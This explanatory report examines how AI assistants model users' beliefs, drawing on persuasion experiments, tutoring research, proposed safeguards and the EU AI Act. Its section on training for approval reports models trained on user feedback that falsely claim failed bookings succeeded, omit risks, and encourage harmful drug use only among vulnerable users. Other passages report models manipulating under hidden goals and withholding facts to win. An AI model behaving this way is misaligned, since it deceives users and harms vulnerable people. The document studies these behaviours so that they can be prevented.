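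*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table compares the effect of giving the model information about the participant with the effects of other changes.

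| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |

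Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversation. None added more than one point of opinion change, while the average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points. The 95% interval for the effect of personal information runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points, so the effect is probably real but very small. The simplest method, which is the closest to a user-belief model, gave the persuading model the participant's initial rating and their own explanation of it. This is more direct evidence of a belief than most assistants get.

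The effect may be small partly because the conversation itself gave the other models information about the user. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and people arguing about immigration soon reveal what they think of it. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having someone's views in advance, beyond what the conversation reveals. Advance information may also add little for many assistants, whose users describe their problem in the first message.

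The models' main advantage was the amount of information they could supply. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling models to rely on facts also made them less accurate. For example, the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A persuader can evidently mislead many people without knowing anything specific about them.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more persuasive than every group of people they competed with, and beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Human persuaders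 who said they had relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who said they had relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one. After five to ten months, the models' average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Other studies have found larger effects of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without such information. This figure combines the advantage of having the information with any advantage of GPT-4 over people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The same paper cites four studies by Matz and colleagues with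 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the reader were significantly more influential than untailored ones. The messages were static, so ChatGPT could not use readers' replies to adapt the untailored ones.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a persuader with an inaccurate user model may be less effective than one with no user model.

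In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements. Participants moved toward its position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. Before they learned about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements.

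However, the chatbot that received the measurements was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, while Wei and colleagues' comparison chatbot received neither the measurements nor those instructions. They didn't test a chatbot with the same instructions and fake measurements, so the experiment can't show whether accurate readings mattered. The chatbot with measurements also asked questions less often, in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without them, and a more assertive style could persuade people whatever their heart rate. With only 24 participants, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

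For a single political conversation, the large experiments are the better guide, and they suggest that knowing a person's opinions in advance adds little. Their averages could still conceal large effects on a few people. If personal information shifted 2% of participants by an extra 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would be

$$0.02 \times 21.5 = 0.43$$

which is exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. Nothing in their results suggests that this happened, but an average this small doesn't rule it out.

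### Knowing a belief and knowing a weakness

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for personalised models, warns that a model could manipulate people if it understood their values, biases, patterns of thinking and emotional vulnerabilities. Knowing what a person believes, such as that a package is missing, is quite different from knowing their vulnerabilities, the conditions that let bad reasons persuade them, such as loneliness, exhaustion or a habit of giving in when someone insists.

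An honest adviser needs to know someone's beliefs in order to correct them. Knowing that the person agrees to almost anything after the third request is less useful to the adviser, but a manipulator would value it more than a complete list of the person's opinions. Wei and colleagues' measurements are closer to this second kind of knowledge, since they may show when someone is agitated but not what they think. Trust in AI, one of the attributes that Holmov and colleagues recovered from language models, also belongs to this second kind, because someone who trusts an assistant completely is easy to mislead on any subject.

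Knowledge of a user's beliefs overlaps with knowledge of their weaknesses. A false belief is a weakness if somebody can profit from it, as a cloud-hosting company can when a user wrongly thinks their local installation is broken. A strong belief in miracle cures suggests which other products a person might buy. Knowing about a weakness can also help protect someone, as when a counsellor avoids suggesting a drink to a client who is recovering from an addiction. The distinction still matters when applying evidence from tutoring, because a conventional learner model records that a pupil can't add fractions, not that the pupil believes whatever an adult says. Decades of safe use of such models therefore provide little reassurance about profiles that record people's emotional weaknesses.

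### Training on approval

An assistant can learn to exploit such weaknesses without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. They repeatedly collected ratings and trained the models towards replies that users liked and away from those they disliked. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was already safety-trained and at first behaved well in almost all their scenarios.

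In one scenario, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a bad rating when told of the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, people were unsure whether to do something risky, such as try smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Leaving them out is misleading selection, like the silence about proposal B in Moore and colleagues' game, except that nobody had told the model to persuade anyone.

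The most important result comes from simulated therapy conversations in which users sought encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded such encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and advise the others appropriately. It could respond in opposite ways to two users whose descriptions differed only in character, for example in how dependent they were on the chatbot. The model learned this targeting even when the descriptions didn't directly call the vulnerable users gullible.

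A simplified calculation shows why training produces this pattern. Suppose a reply earns one point if the user likes it and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that vulnerable users like only encouragement and everyone else likes only sound advice.

| What the assistant does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 1.00 |

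An assistant that can't tell its users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice, because most users prefer it, and this protects the vulnerable minority. If the assistant can identify the vulnerable users, that protection disappears and training rewards it for harming them.

The effect of manipulation on reward also depends on how accurate the user model is. Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of vulnerable users but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 16 of the 20 who are vulnerable and 98 of the 980 who are not. Only 14% of the flagged users would be vulnerable, so encouraging them would lower the average reward. If the assistant wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, 62% of the flagged users would be vulnerable, and encouraging them would raise it. In tutoring, a more accurate model of the student does no harm and may help, but when an assistant is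 rewarded for approval, greater accuracy can create an incentive to harm a small group of users.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour, with limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, those tests didn't distinguish the harmful model from the original one anyway. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

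These are early results from small models (27 billion parameters at most) and simulated users. Other language models, following instructions, produced the users' ratings, and the descriptions gave the trained model clear clues to each user's character. A real assistant would have to find such clues in conversations or a memory profile. Williams and colleagues argue that the results still matter if even a small fraction of real people reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but their experiments can't show how large that fraction is or how easily a model could find those people.

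### Evidence since 2024

Training on real people's reactions has since produced a milder version of the problem, in which a model found an easy way to please users in general but did not single out vulnerable ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model partly to attract "Love Reactions", which users can leave on a message. When this goal had a high weight, the model overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which had often earned the reaction before, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. With a moderate weight, the share rose to 2.0%, without the repetitive goodbyes.

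Instructions, like training, can change how often a model uses manipulative techniques. In experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering an investor towards a riskier fund. They told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques and another, with the same kind of goal, not to deceive people or invent information. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's contained a manipulative cue, most often an appeal to fear, an appeal to guilt or an attack on another group.

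Surprisingly, the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's opinions on policy, though both changed them more than a set of written cards did. But in the health experiments, the version with manipulative instructions reversed people's preferences between two supplements more often than the other version. A covert goal can evidently shape people's decisions even if an assistant mostly avoids obvious pressure, so counting manipulative phrases would miss some of the influence.

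Manipulative behaviour also varies a great deal with the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to office work, varying the instructions, incentives and difficulty. Instructions and binding incentives mattered most when models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, while difficulty mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent facts. A model's rank in one setting was almost unrelated to its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055, so it may make little sense to describe a model as manipulative or not.

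Assistants also influence people without being given a persuasive goal. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) found persuasive strategies in virtually all of the everyday conversations they examined, mostly appeals to logic or numbers. Conversations about mental health contained more appeals to emotion. Most of this may be harmless or useful, since good advisers give reasons. But when an assistant already influences people in nearly every conversation, a slightly bad objective is enough to turn that influence in a bad direction.

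None of these later studies repeated Williams and colleagues' central test with real people, so we still don't know whether training on actual users' approval would teach a current model to single out vulnerable users. The milder findings show that models learn to exploit easy sources of approval and use more manipulative techniques when their instructions favour it, and both behaviours could contribute to such targeting.

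### The objective and the user model

The objective looks more important than the user model. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 withheld facts because it was instructed to win. If it had instead been instructed to help the target choose well, the same knowledge of the target would have given it good reason to mention proposal B. A fraction tutor can hold a detailed record of a pupil's false beliefs without endangering the pupil, because nobody benefits if the pupil goes on adding denominators. An assistant with a bad objective can do a lot of damage even without a user model, by making dozens of claims, some of them false, to people who trust it.

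The user model becomes important when an assistant would not be rewarded for harming everyone. In the therapy conversations, most users disliked harmful encouragement, so a model that treated everybody alike would have learned to give good advice. Similarly, a company that misled all its customers would soon attract complaints, but one that misled only those who never complain might not. This kind of harm requires both the objective and the user model, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each one causes.

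Preventing assistants from modelling beliefs would be a poor defence against manipulation, because it would do little to stop them from persuading users with large amounts of information. It would also remove the benefits seen in BASIS, where working out a user's false belief helped models solve the real problem. Records of emotional weaknesses deserve much stricter treatment than records of beliefs, since they help a manipulator more and improve most answers less.

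Developers should avoid combining a detailed profile of a user with a reward for that user's approval. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually anonymous to the model they rate. A model can learn to please such raters on average, but it can't learn which of them are lonely. A memory profile removes that anonymity, and if the user's own ratings train the assistant, it can learn how to win approval from people with that kind of profile. Tutoring software has mostly avoided this because its designers judged it by test scores. If they had rewarded it for students' satisfaction instead, GPT Base's users would not have penalized it for handing out answers, because they didn't notice that they had learned less.

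## Which safeguards does tutoring research suggest?

An assistant that has detailed profiles of its users has one less incentive to exploit them if it isn't rewarded for their approval. It may still misjudge what a user believes, correct the user based on a guess, or store that guess for years. Tutoring researchers have worked on similar problems, and their solutions suggest several safeguards. Most of the evidence comes from students or simulations rather than people using assistants.

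| Safeguard | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|
| Let users see and challenge the model | Small classroom experiments, and a study of 19 chatbot users |
| Match the response to the certainty of the estimate | Experiments with language models and simulated users |
| Store only relevant beliefs, with evidence and dates | Extrapolated, partly from predictions of students' answers |
| Reduce help as the user improves | Trials showing that too much help harms students, extrapolated to assistants |
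| Watch for beliefs that harden without good evidence | Simulations only |

### Letting people see and challenge the model

An open learner model is one that the student can inspect and sometimes change. *Open Learner Models*, a set of lecture slides, places such designs on a scale from system control to student control. The table describes four of these designs and how each might work in an assistant whose user thinks a Python package is missing.

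| Design | What the student can do | Who settles a dispute | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | Look at the model | The system | The user can read "thinks the package is missing" but can't change it |
| Persuadable | Challenge an entry and answer questions to support the challenge | The system | The assistant changes the entry if the user can say where the package is |
| Negotiated | Challenge, offer evidence and suggest compromises, as the system can too | Neither side | The assistant keeps the user's account beside its own inference |
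| Editable | Change an entry directly | The student | The user deletes the entry |

*Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) describes how Mr Collins, a language tutoring system from 1995, handled disagreements with students. The system stored its own inference about each part of the student's knowledge alongside the student's stated confidence. Either side could challenge the other, ask for an explanation or offer evidence. If they still disagreed, the system kept both estimates and showed both to the student. The nine students in one study challenged entries they disagreed with, and most were happy for the system to challenge them in return.

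An assistant and its user can disagree about what the user believes and about whether that belief is true. The user usually knows more about what they believe. If they say they never thought the package was missing, the assistant should immediately correct its record of their belief, but it should change its estimate of where the package is only as much as the evidence justifies. Mr Collins is therefore a useful precedent for keeping two accounts side by side, but an assistant also needs a third record for its own view of the facts.

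Showing students a tutor's model of their knowledge can help them learn, at least when the display also asks them to think about what they know. Long and Aleven (2013), in *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, tested such a display with 62 seventh-graders learning to solve equations. The tutor asked students to assess themselves, waited before updating its skill bars, and showed their progress on each type of problem. Students with this display scored significantly higher on the final test than students without it. In a larger follow-up by the same researchers, the display helped only when students also had some control over which problems they practised. An experiment with a database tutor found no significant difference in test scores overall, although weaker students did better if they could see their models.

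Some evidence also suggests that discussing the model improves self-assessment. In *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, Kerly and Bull (2008) tested two versions of a system that showed 25 children, aged 10 and 11, how well they understood science topics. One version only displayed the model, as faces that smiled to varying degrees, while the other also let children discuss it with a chatbot. Self-assessment became more accurate in both groups, but improved significantly more in the group that could discuss the model. Al-Shanfari, Demmans Epp and colleagues (2020) found in *Visualising alignment to support students' judgment of confidence in open learner models* that students also judged their own knowledge better when a display compared their confidence with the system's estimate.

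Bull acknowledges that most studies of negotiated and other interactive models were quite limited. Several had about ten participants and mainly measured whether people liked the system. This evidence doesn't show that adults who read an assistant's record of their beliefs will form more accurate ones. Seeing a mistaken estimate displayed can also lead people to accept it, especially if they assume that the computer knows better.

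### Opening up a chatbot

A tutor's skill bars come from a record that its designers defined. A chatbot's estimate of its user may exist only as activations inside a neural network, so someone first has to find and translate it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes a prototype that does this for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. The prototype uses simple formulas to read the four estimates from the model's activations and displays them in a panel beside the conversation. If the user changes an estimate, the system shifts the activations to match and generates a new answer.

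The controls revealed effects that a user would struggle to notice in a single reply. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it falsely said that there were no direct flights. A participant who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after making the same change.

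The prototype's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. The 19 participants rated their desire to see the estimates 6.11 out of 7 on average, and they valued being able to change them. However, five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy, including targeted advertising. One woman got around the chatbot's bias and received better answers by setting her gender to male, but said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match who she was.

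Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate. That trust could be misplaced, because guessing someone's age correctly doesn't make a chatbot's medical advice better. The study measured people's reactions rather than the quality of their decisions, and most participants were students or researchers. It therefore can't show whether a dashboard protects ordinary users from echoing or manipulation.

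A fixed panel also shows only the attributes that its designers chose. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, developed a more flexible method in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They trained a decoder, a second language model that reads the assistant's activations and answers questions about the user in plain words. To check the decoder, they looked at what the assistant's replies implied about the user. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the assistant names an office in Tokyo, it is evidently treating the person as living in Japan.

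On real conversations, the decoder correctly identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the gender implied by the model's own replies 73% of the time. The second result matters more for transparency, because a display should show the assumption that shapes the answer, even if the assumption is wrong. Choi and colleagues could test only gender this way, and only in the smaller of their two models, because the questions they tried for other attributes pushed the model towards particular answers.

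Asking an assistant what it thinks of you is a poor substitute for such tools. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a related method that can also read user attributes and can detect when a model has used a secret hint but doesn't mention it when asked. Developers can also use what they find to change the model's assumptions about the user, as Cheng and colleagues did to reduce flattery.

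Commercial memory pages show stored text instead of activations. By late 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT let users read and delete a list of saved memories, and Anthropic's Claude let them read and edit a summary of what it remembered. ChatGPT could also draw on earlier conversations without listing everything it took from them. A memory page can't show what the model infers anew in each conversation. If a user deletes an entry about their income, the model may infer the same income from their next question about flights.

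A complete list of stored beliefs doesn't show how the assistant uses them. A user might read "thinks the local installation is broken" without suspecting that this belief is why the assistant keeps recommending its operator's cloud hosting. Bull describes an older teaching system that handled this better. It could highlight passages it had included or left out because of the learner model, with notes such as "This was included because your level was: basic". An assistant could similarly show which facts it had omitted because of the user's profile. Nobody has tested whether this would prevent misleading selection, and a dishonest operator could switch it off.

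### When users edit the model for approval

Users may also change a profile to get the answers they want. *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models* describes a conflict between giving students control and keeping the model valid, and proposes limited controls as part of the solution. The conflict appeared in a study Bull describes, in which 110 children aged 10 to 12 could discuss and change a model of their biology knowledge. They tended to raise their levels rather than lower them. When a teacher took part, the changes followed the teacher and child's discussion of each concept.

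Some tutoring systems test a student's claims before accepting them. If a student disputes EER-Tutor's estimate of how well they know a concept in database design, the system asks questions on that concept and uses the answers to decide whether to change the estimate. An assistant can't test users every time they mention their expertise, and most adults would resent it. But the assistant can limit how much an unverified claim changes its estimate of what a user knows.

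In the earlier example, an administrator's report that a package was missing raised the assistant's estimate from 0.1 to 0.69. But suppose only half of the people whose profiles say "administrator" are administrators, and the rest are right no more often than ordinary users. Suppose also that both groups report a package missing 80% of the time when it is. When it isn't, real administrators wrongly report it missing 4% of the time and the others 40%, an average of 22%. A report then multiplies the odds by only 0.80/0.22, or about 3.6, and raises the probability to 0.29.

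A developer could therefore let users decide how the assistant addresses them and what it records as their beliefs, but have it treat their claims of expertise as limited evidence. An entry such as "wants support in arguments with colleagues" could change the tone of a reply without changing the assistant's judgement of who was at fault.

### Deciding whether to hint, ask or correct

Even a well-kept record contains uncertain guesses. The earlier rule for corrections also works for hints and questions. It weighs the benefit $B$ of a needed response against the harm $C$ of a needless one. If $p$ is the probability that the user holds the misconception, each response is worth $pB - (1-p)C$ on average.

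The values in the table are illustrative. Correcting a real misconception scores 1, and a needless correction scores −2. Asking a question that settles the matter subtracts 0.3 for the user's time and patience, so it scores 0.7 if it leads to a needed correction and −0.3 if no correction is needed. A hint, such as a suggestion to check the other environments, scores 0.6 if needed and −0.1 if not. The probabilities come from the earlier example of a fairly accurate detector, with 1%, 10% or 30% of users holding the misconception. In the last column, 10% hold it and a second independent check agrees with the first.

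| Response | $p$ = 7% | $p$ = 47% | $p$ = 77% | $p$ = 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer the request | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give a hint | −0.05 | **0.23** | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Ask a question | −0.23 | 0.17 | **0.47** | 0.58 |
| Correct directly | −1.79 | −0.59 | 0.31 | **0.64** |

With these values, the assistant should simply answer the request when the probability that the user holds the false belief is below about 14%, give a hint up to 67%, ask a question up to 85%, and correct the user above that. The thresholds would be different for other tasks. When someone is about to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, missing a false belief could do so much harm that the assistant should speak up even if it probably misunderstood them. Before it corrects someone's political views, it should be very sure of what they believe and that they are wrong.

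The value $p$ has to cover both kinds of doubt. If the assistant is 88% sure that the user holds a belief and 82% sure that the belief is false, and the two judgements are independent, the probability that the user needs correcting is about 72%. At that probability, the assistant should ask what the user believes, or check the facts, before correcting the user.

Developers can also train an assistant to choose its response as a separate step. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, had three small language models choose between clarifying, agreeing and countering before writing each reply. A simplified version of their reward is

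$$R = \eta A - \alpha N_{\text{ask}} - \beta N_{\text{counter}} - \gamma S$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, $N_{\text{ask}}$ and $N_{\text{counter}}$ count the times the model asks and counters, and $S$ is 1 if it agrees with a misleading hint. The other four letters are the weights on these terms. The $\beta$ term applies only when the user has given no hint, and the $\gamma$ term only when they have. For each question, Ranaldi and Pucci generated several conversations with a simulated user and trained the model on the most successful one. They also trained a component to choose the weights based on the user's message.

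After training, the models followed misleading hints much less often. On multiple-choice questions, the rate fell from 44% to 12% for Llama-3-8B, from 41% to 8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50% to 9% for Gemma3-12B. Accuracy also improved. Llama's rose from 45% to 65%, while instructing the untrained model to choose an action first raised it only to 52%. Ranaldi and Pucci selected questions on which models tended to follow hints, so the initial rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

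The weights also show how a well-meant product decision could encourage echoing. When a request contained a false premise, such as a wrong claim about who wrote a book, Llama's first move depended on the penalties as follows.

| Cost of asking | Cost of agreeing | Asks | Counters | Agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Low | High | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| High | Low | 14% | 24% | 62% |

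A company that discourages follow-up questions because users find them tedious could end up with an assistant that accepts false premises instead.

The experiments don't show whether the trained models would respect a user who is right. In the tests, the hint always differed from the correct answer, and the reward never penalized countering when the user had given a hint, so a model that contradicted every opinion would have scored well. Training on a realistic mixture of right and wrong hints would test the method better, since experts judged that more than half of programmers' instructions in Ruan and colleagues' sample were correct and complete. Ranaldi and Pucci's action labels are still useful, because a developer can log them and check whether an assistant counters some groups of users more than others. Someone must also check the replies themselves, since a reply labelled as a counter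 may still be flattering.

### Limiting what the assistant stores

A tutor for fractions has no reason to record a pupil's religion. Almost any detail about a user might one day be useful to a general assistant, so its developers need a stricter rule than usefulness. One option is to store a belief only if it affects a task the user has asked for help with, and to keep enough context to check the belief later. An entry for the missing package might look like this.

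| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Belief | The user thinks the package isn't installed |
| Evidence | The user asked to reinstall it after an error message |
| Date | 3 December 2026 |
| Assistant's own estimate | Installed in another environment, according to a listing from the same day |
| Permitted use | Choosing how to explain the fix |
| Expiry | When the program runs, or after one week |

Bull describes Next-TELL, a learner model that combined data from several sources and listed each piece of evidence with its source and weight, so that students and teachers could judge how well supported an estimate was. Bull also warns that a model that draws on several systems can quickly go out of date if some of them send no data. An assistant has this problem constantly, because it doesn't see most of what its users read, try or discuss with other people.

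Expiry can be gradual. Suppose the assistant is 88% sure that a user holds a misconception, and each day one in ten such users discovers the mistake. After a week, the probability is

$$0.88 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.42$$

Under the thresholds above, an entry that justified a correction on the first day would justify only a hint a week later. Tutoring data give some support for discounting old evidence, since Khajah and colleagues predicted students' answers much better after adding forgetting to Bayesian knowledge tracing. The right discount rate for an adult's beliefs is unknown and must vary widely, since someone may believe a package is missing for only a few hours but hold a political view for decades.

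A user's profile should not include inferred vulnerabilities, such as loneliness or a tendency to give in under pressure, because they help a manipulator more than they improve most answers. The evidence for this comes mainly from simulated users, since no trial has compared assistants that store such inferences with assistants that don't.

Even with a ban on storage, the network can infer from the current conversation that a user is lonely, so the developer also has to restrict how the assistant uses that inference. Choi and colleagues suggest that their decoders could support guardrails that block personalisation based on attributes the user didn't mean to disclose. The assistant must still be able to respond when someone appears to be in danger, but it can do so without saving a label such as "emotionally dependent" for later use. If a user chooses to disclose a health condition or an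 addiction and asks the assistant to remember it so that it can avoid harmful suggestions, the user should be able to withdraw that information just as easily.

### Reducing help as the user improves

Tutors fade their support by giving less help as a student becomes more competent. A fraction tutor might start with a complete worked example, then leave out the last step, then offer only hints. The learner model's estimate determines when the tutor moves on. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, the tutor could still offer hints at an estimate of 0.69 and withdraw them at 0.92.

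Gradually reducing help makes sense because too much of it can replace practice, as it did for the Turkish students who copied from GPT Base. Wood and Middleton's study of children building a puzzle supports adjusting help to the learner. Neither study tested an assistant that reduced its help to adults over months of use.

Fading requires evidence of what the person can do alone. Suppose people who understand Python environments get a program running 90% of the time, but people who don't understand them also succeed 90% of the time with the assistant's help. In the notation of knowledge tracing, a success then multiplies the odds of understanding by

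$$\frac{1-S}{G} = \frac{0.9}{0.9} = 1$$

so it provides no evidence at all. An assistant that counted such successes would withdraw its help from people who still depended on it. It would do better to ask the user to try the next step first, or to notice that they had solved a similar problem on their own.

Fading should be optional for most users. Someone learning to program may welcome an assistant that gradually stops writing the code, but someone who just needs a working website has good reason to be annoyed by it. If the user hasn't said which they want, the assistant can fix the problem and offer to explain how to find the right environment next time.

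### Protecting users from entrenched beliefs

An assistant could also use its model of a user's beliefs to notice when a conversation is making them certain of something false. In *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) simulated a user who wondered whether a neighbour was a spy. Each turn produced weak evidence, and a chatbot chose what to report. In 90% of turns, it picked whatever was most likely to make the user keep their current view. The user updated by Bayes' rule and allowed for the possibility that the chatbot was sycophantic, but after 50 turns was still more than 90% sure of the spy theory in 53.6% of 1,000 simulations.

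Beaumaster and Schrater then added a monitor. When the user's confidence rose while their uncertainty fell quickly, it moved their belief 30% of the way back towards an even split. A belief of 0.9 would become

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

Another version saved the user's belief when it looked healthy and restored an earlier saved belief if the user seemed to resist correction. A third version applied pressure continuously, in proportion to the estimated risk.

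| Method | Users over 90% sure of the spy theory | Average final belief in it |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 53.6% | 0.54 |
| Monitor that intervenes when certainty rises | 16.6% | 0.40 |
| Monitor that restores earlier beliefs | 9.0% | 0.32 |
| Continuous pressure | 0% | 0.50 |

The continuous version eliminated extreme beliefs by keeping everyone close to maximum uncertainty, so users learned nothing. Beaumaster and Schrater therefore propose rejecting any method whose average final belief lies between 0.45 and 0.55. This test is crude because an average near 0.5 can mean that everyone is undecided, or that half are sure of one thing and half of the opposite. Without a monitor, the average was 0.54, which is also in that range, although more than half of those users were nearly certain.

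The largest obstacle to using the method is that the monitor edits the simulated user's beliefs directly, which no assistant can do to a person. A real assistant would have to talk to the user, for example by reminding them that last week they had thought of innocent explanations for the neighbour's behaviour and asking what had changed. The simulation can't predict whether the user would then reconsider or conclude that the assistant was part of the plot.

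Its results also depend on assumptions about how people react. In a further experiment, users who wanted confirmation reached extreme beliefs in 38.7% of simulations, compared with 0.8% for users who wanted the truth. When Beaumaster and Schrater assumed less resistance to correction, the rates were 11.2% and 6.1%. The monitor correctly identified the kind of user only 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance, so an assistant shouldn't rely on it to label people as seeking confirmation.

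Tests with GPT-4o as the chatbot were inconclusive about which monitor is better. The users were still simulated, and GPT-4o had instructions to be highly sycophantic. The ranking of the monitors depended on how to count the many replies that neither confirmed nor denied the user's suspicion. If those replies counted as confirmation, the rate of extreme beliefs was 100% without a monitor, 47% with the simple monitor and 16.5% with the version that restored earlier beliefs. If they didn't count, the rates were 55.8%, 0% and 37% respectively. Without the sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o produced almost no extreme beliefs, which suggests that operators should fix such instructions before they add a monitor.

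A monitor of this kind can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones, so it would also push back against a user who had become certain for good reasons, for example after reading a full listing of installed packages. Beaumaster and Schrater warn that an operator could misuse the monitor by having it resist only conclusions the operator dislikes, and they recommend telling users when it is active. An assistant could reduce both risks by intervening only when a user's certainty has grown faster than the evidence for it.

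### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these limits into law. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs could plausibly meet that condition, while one that sold somebody an unnecessary hosting plan probably wouldn't. The Act also doesn't list loneliness or exhaustion among the vulnerabilities it protects.

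The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as heart rate, but not from ordinary text. A classroom version of the headset that Wei and colleagues tested would therefore raise legal problems that a chatbot inferring a pupil's mood from typed messages might not. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

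The Act classes educational systems as high-risk if they decide on admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education suits a student or monitor cheating in tests. This includes systems that use their evaluation to steer a student's learning, as many adaptive tutors do. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027. A general assistant that an adult uses at home is usually not high-risk under these rules, even if it stores far more about its user than a fraction tutor stores about a pupil.

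## How should assistants that model beliefs be tested?

An assistant can correctly record that its user wrongly thinks a Python package is missing and still repeat the mistake in its reply. It can also give an accurate reply that doesn't change the user's mind. Developers therefore have to test the record, the replies and the effect on users separately.

### Is the record right?

The simplest check is to show people what an assistant has inferred about them. In Jain and colleagues' study, students read two models' guesses about their political views. Claude Sonnet 4's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. For some of the remaining students, the model made no guess, which is better than guessing wrongly.

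People may accept a vague description of their beliefs that would fit almost anyone, so a stricter test is to have the assistant predict a specific answer before the user gives it, such as how likely the user thinks it is that a package is missing. Users' own answers can also be wrong. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared a chart of their values inferred from chats with one based on a standard survey, without knowing which was which. Three quarters chose the survey-based chart, but some participants realised that they had misread survey questions.

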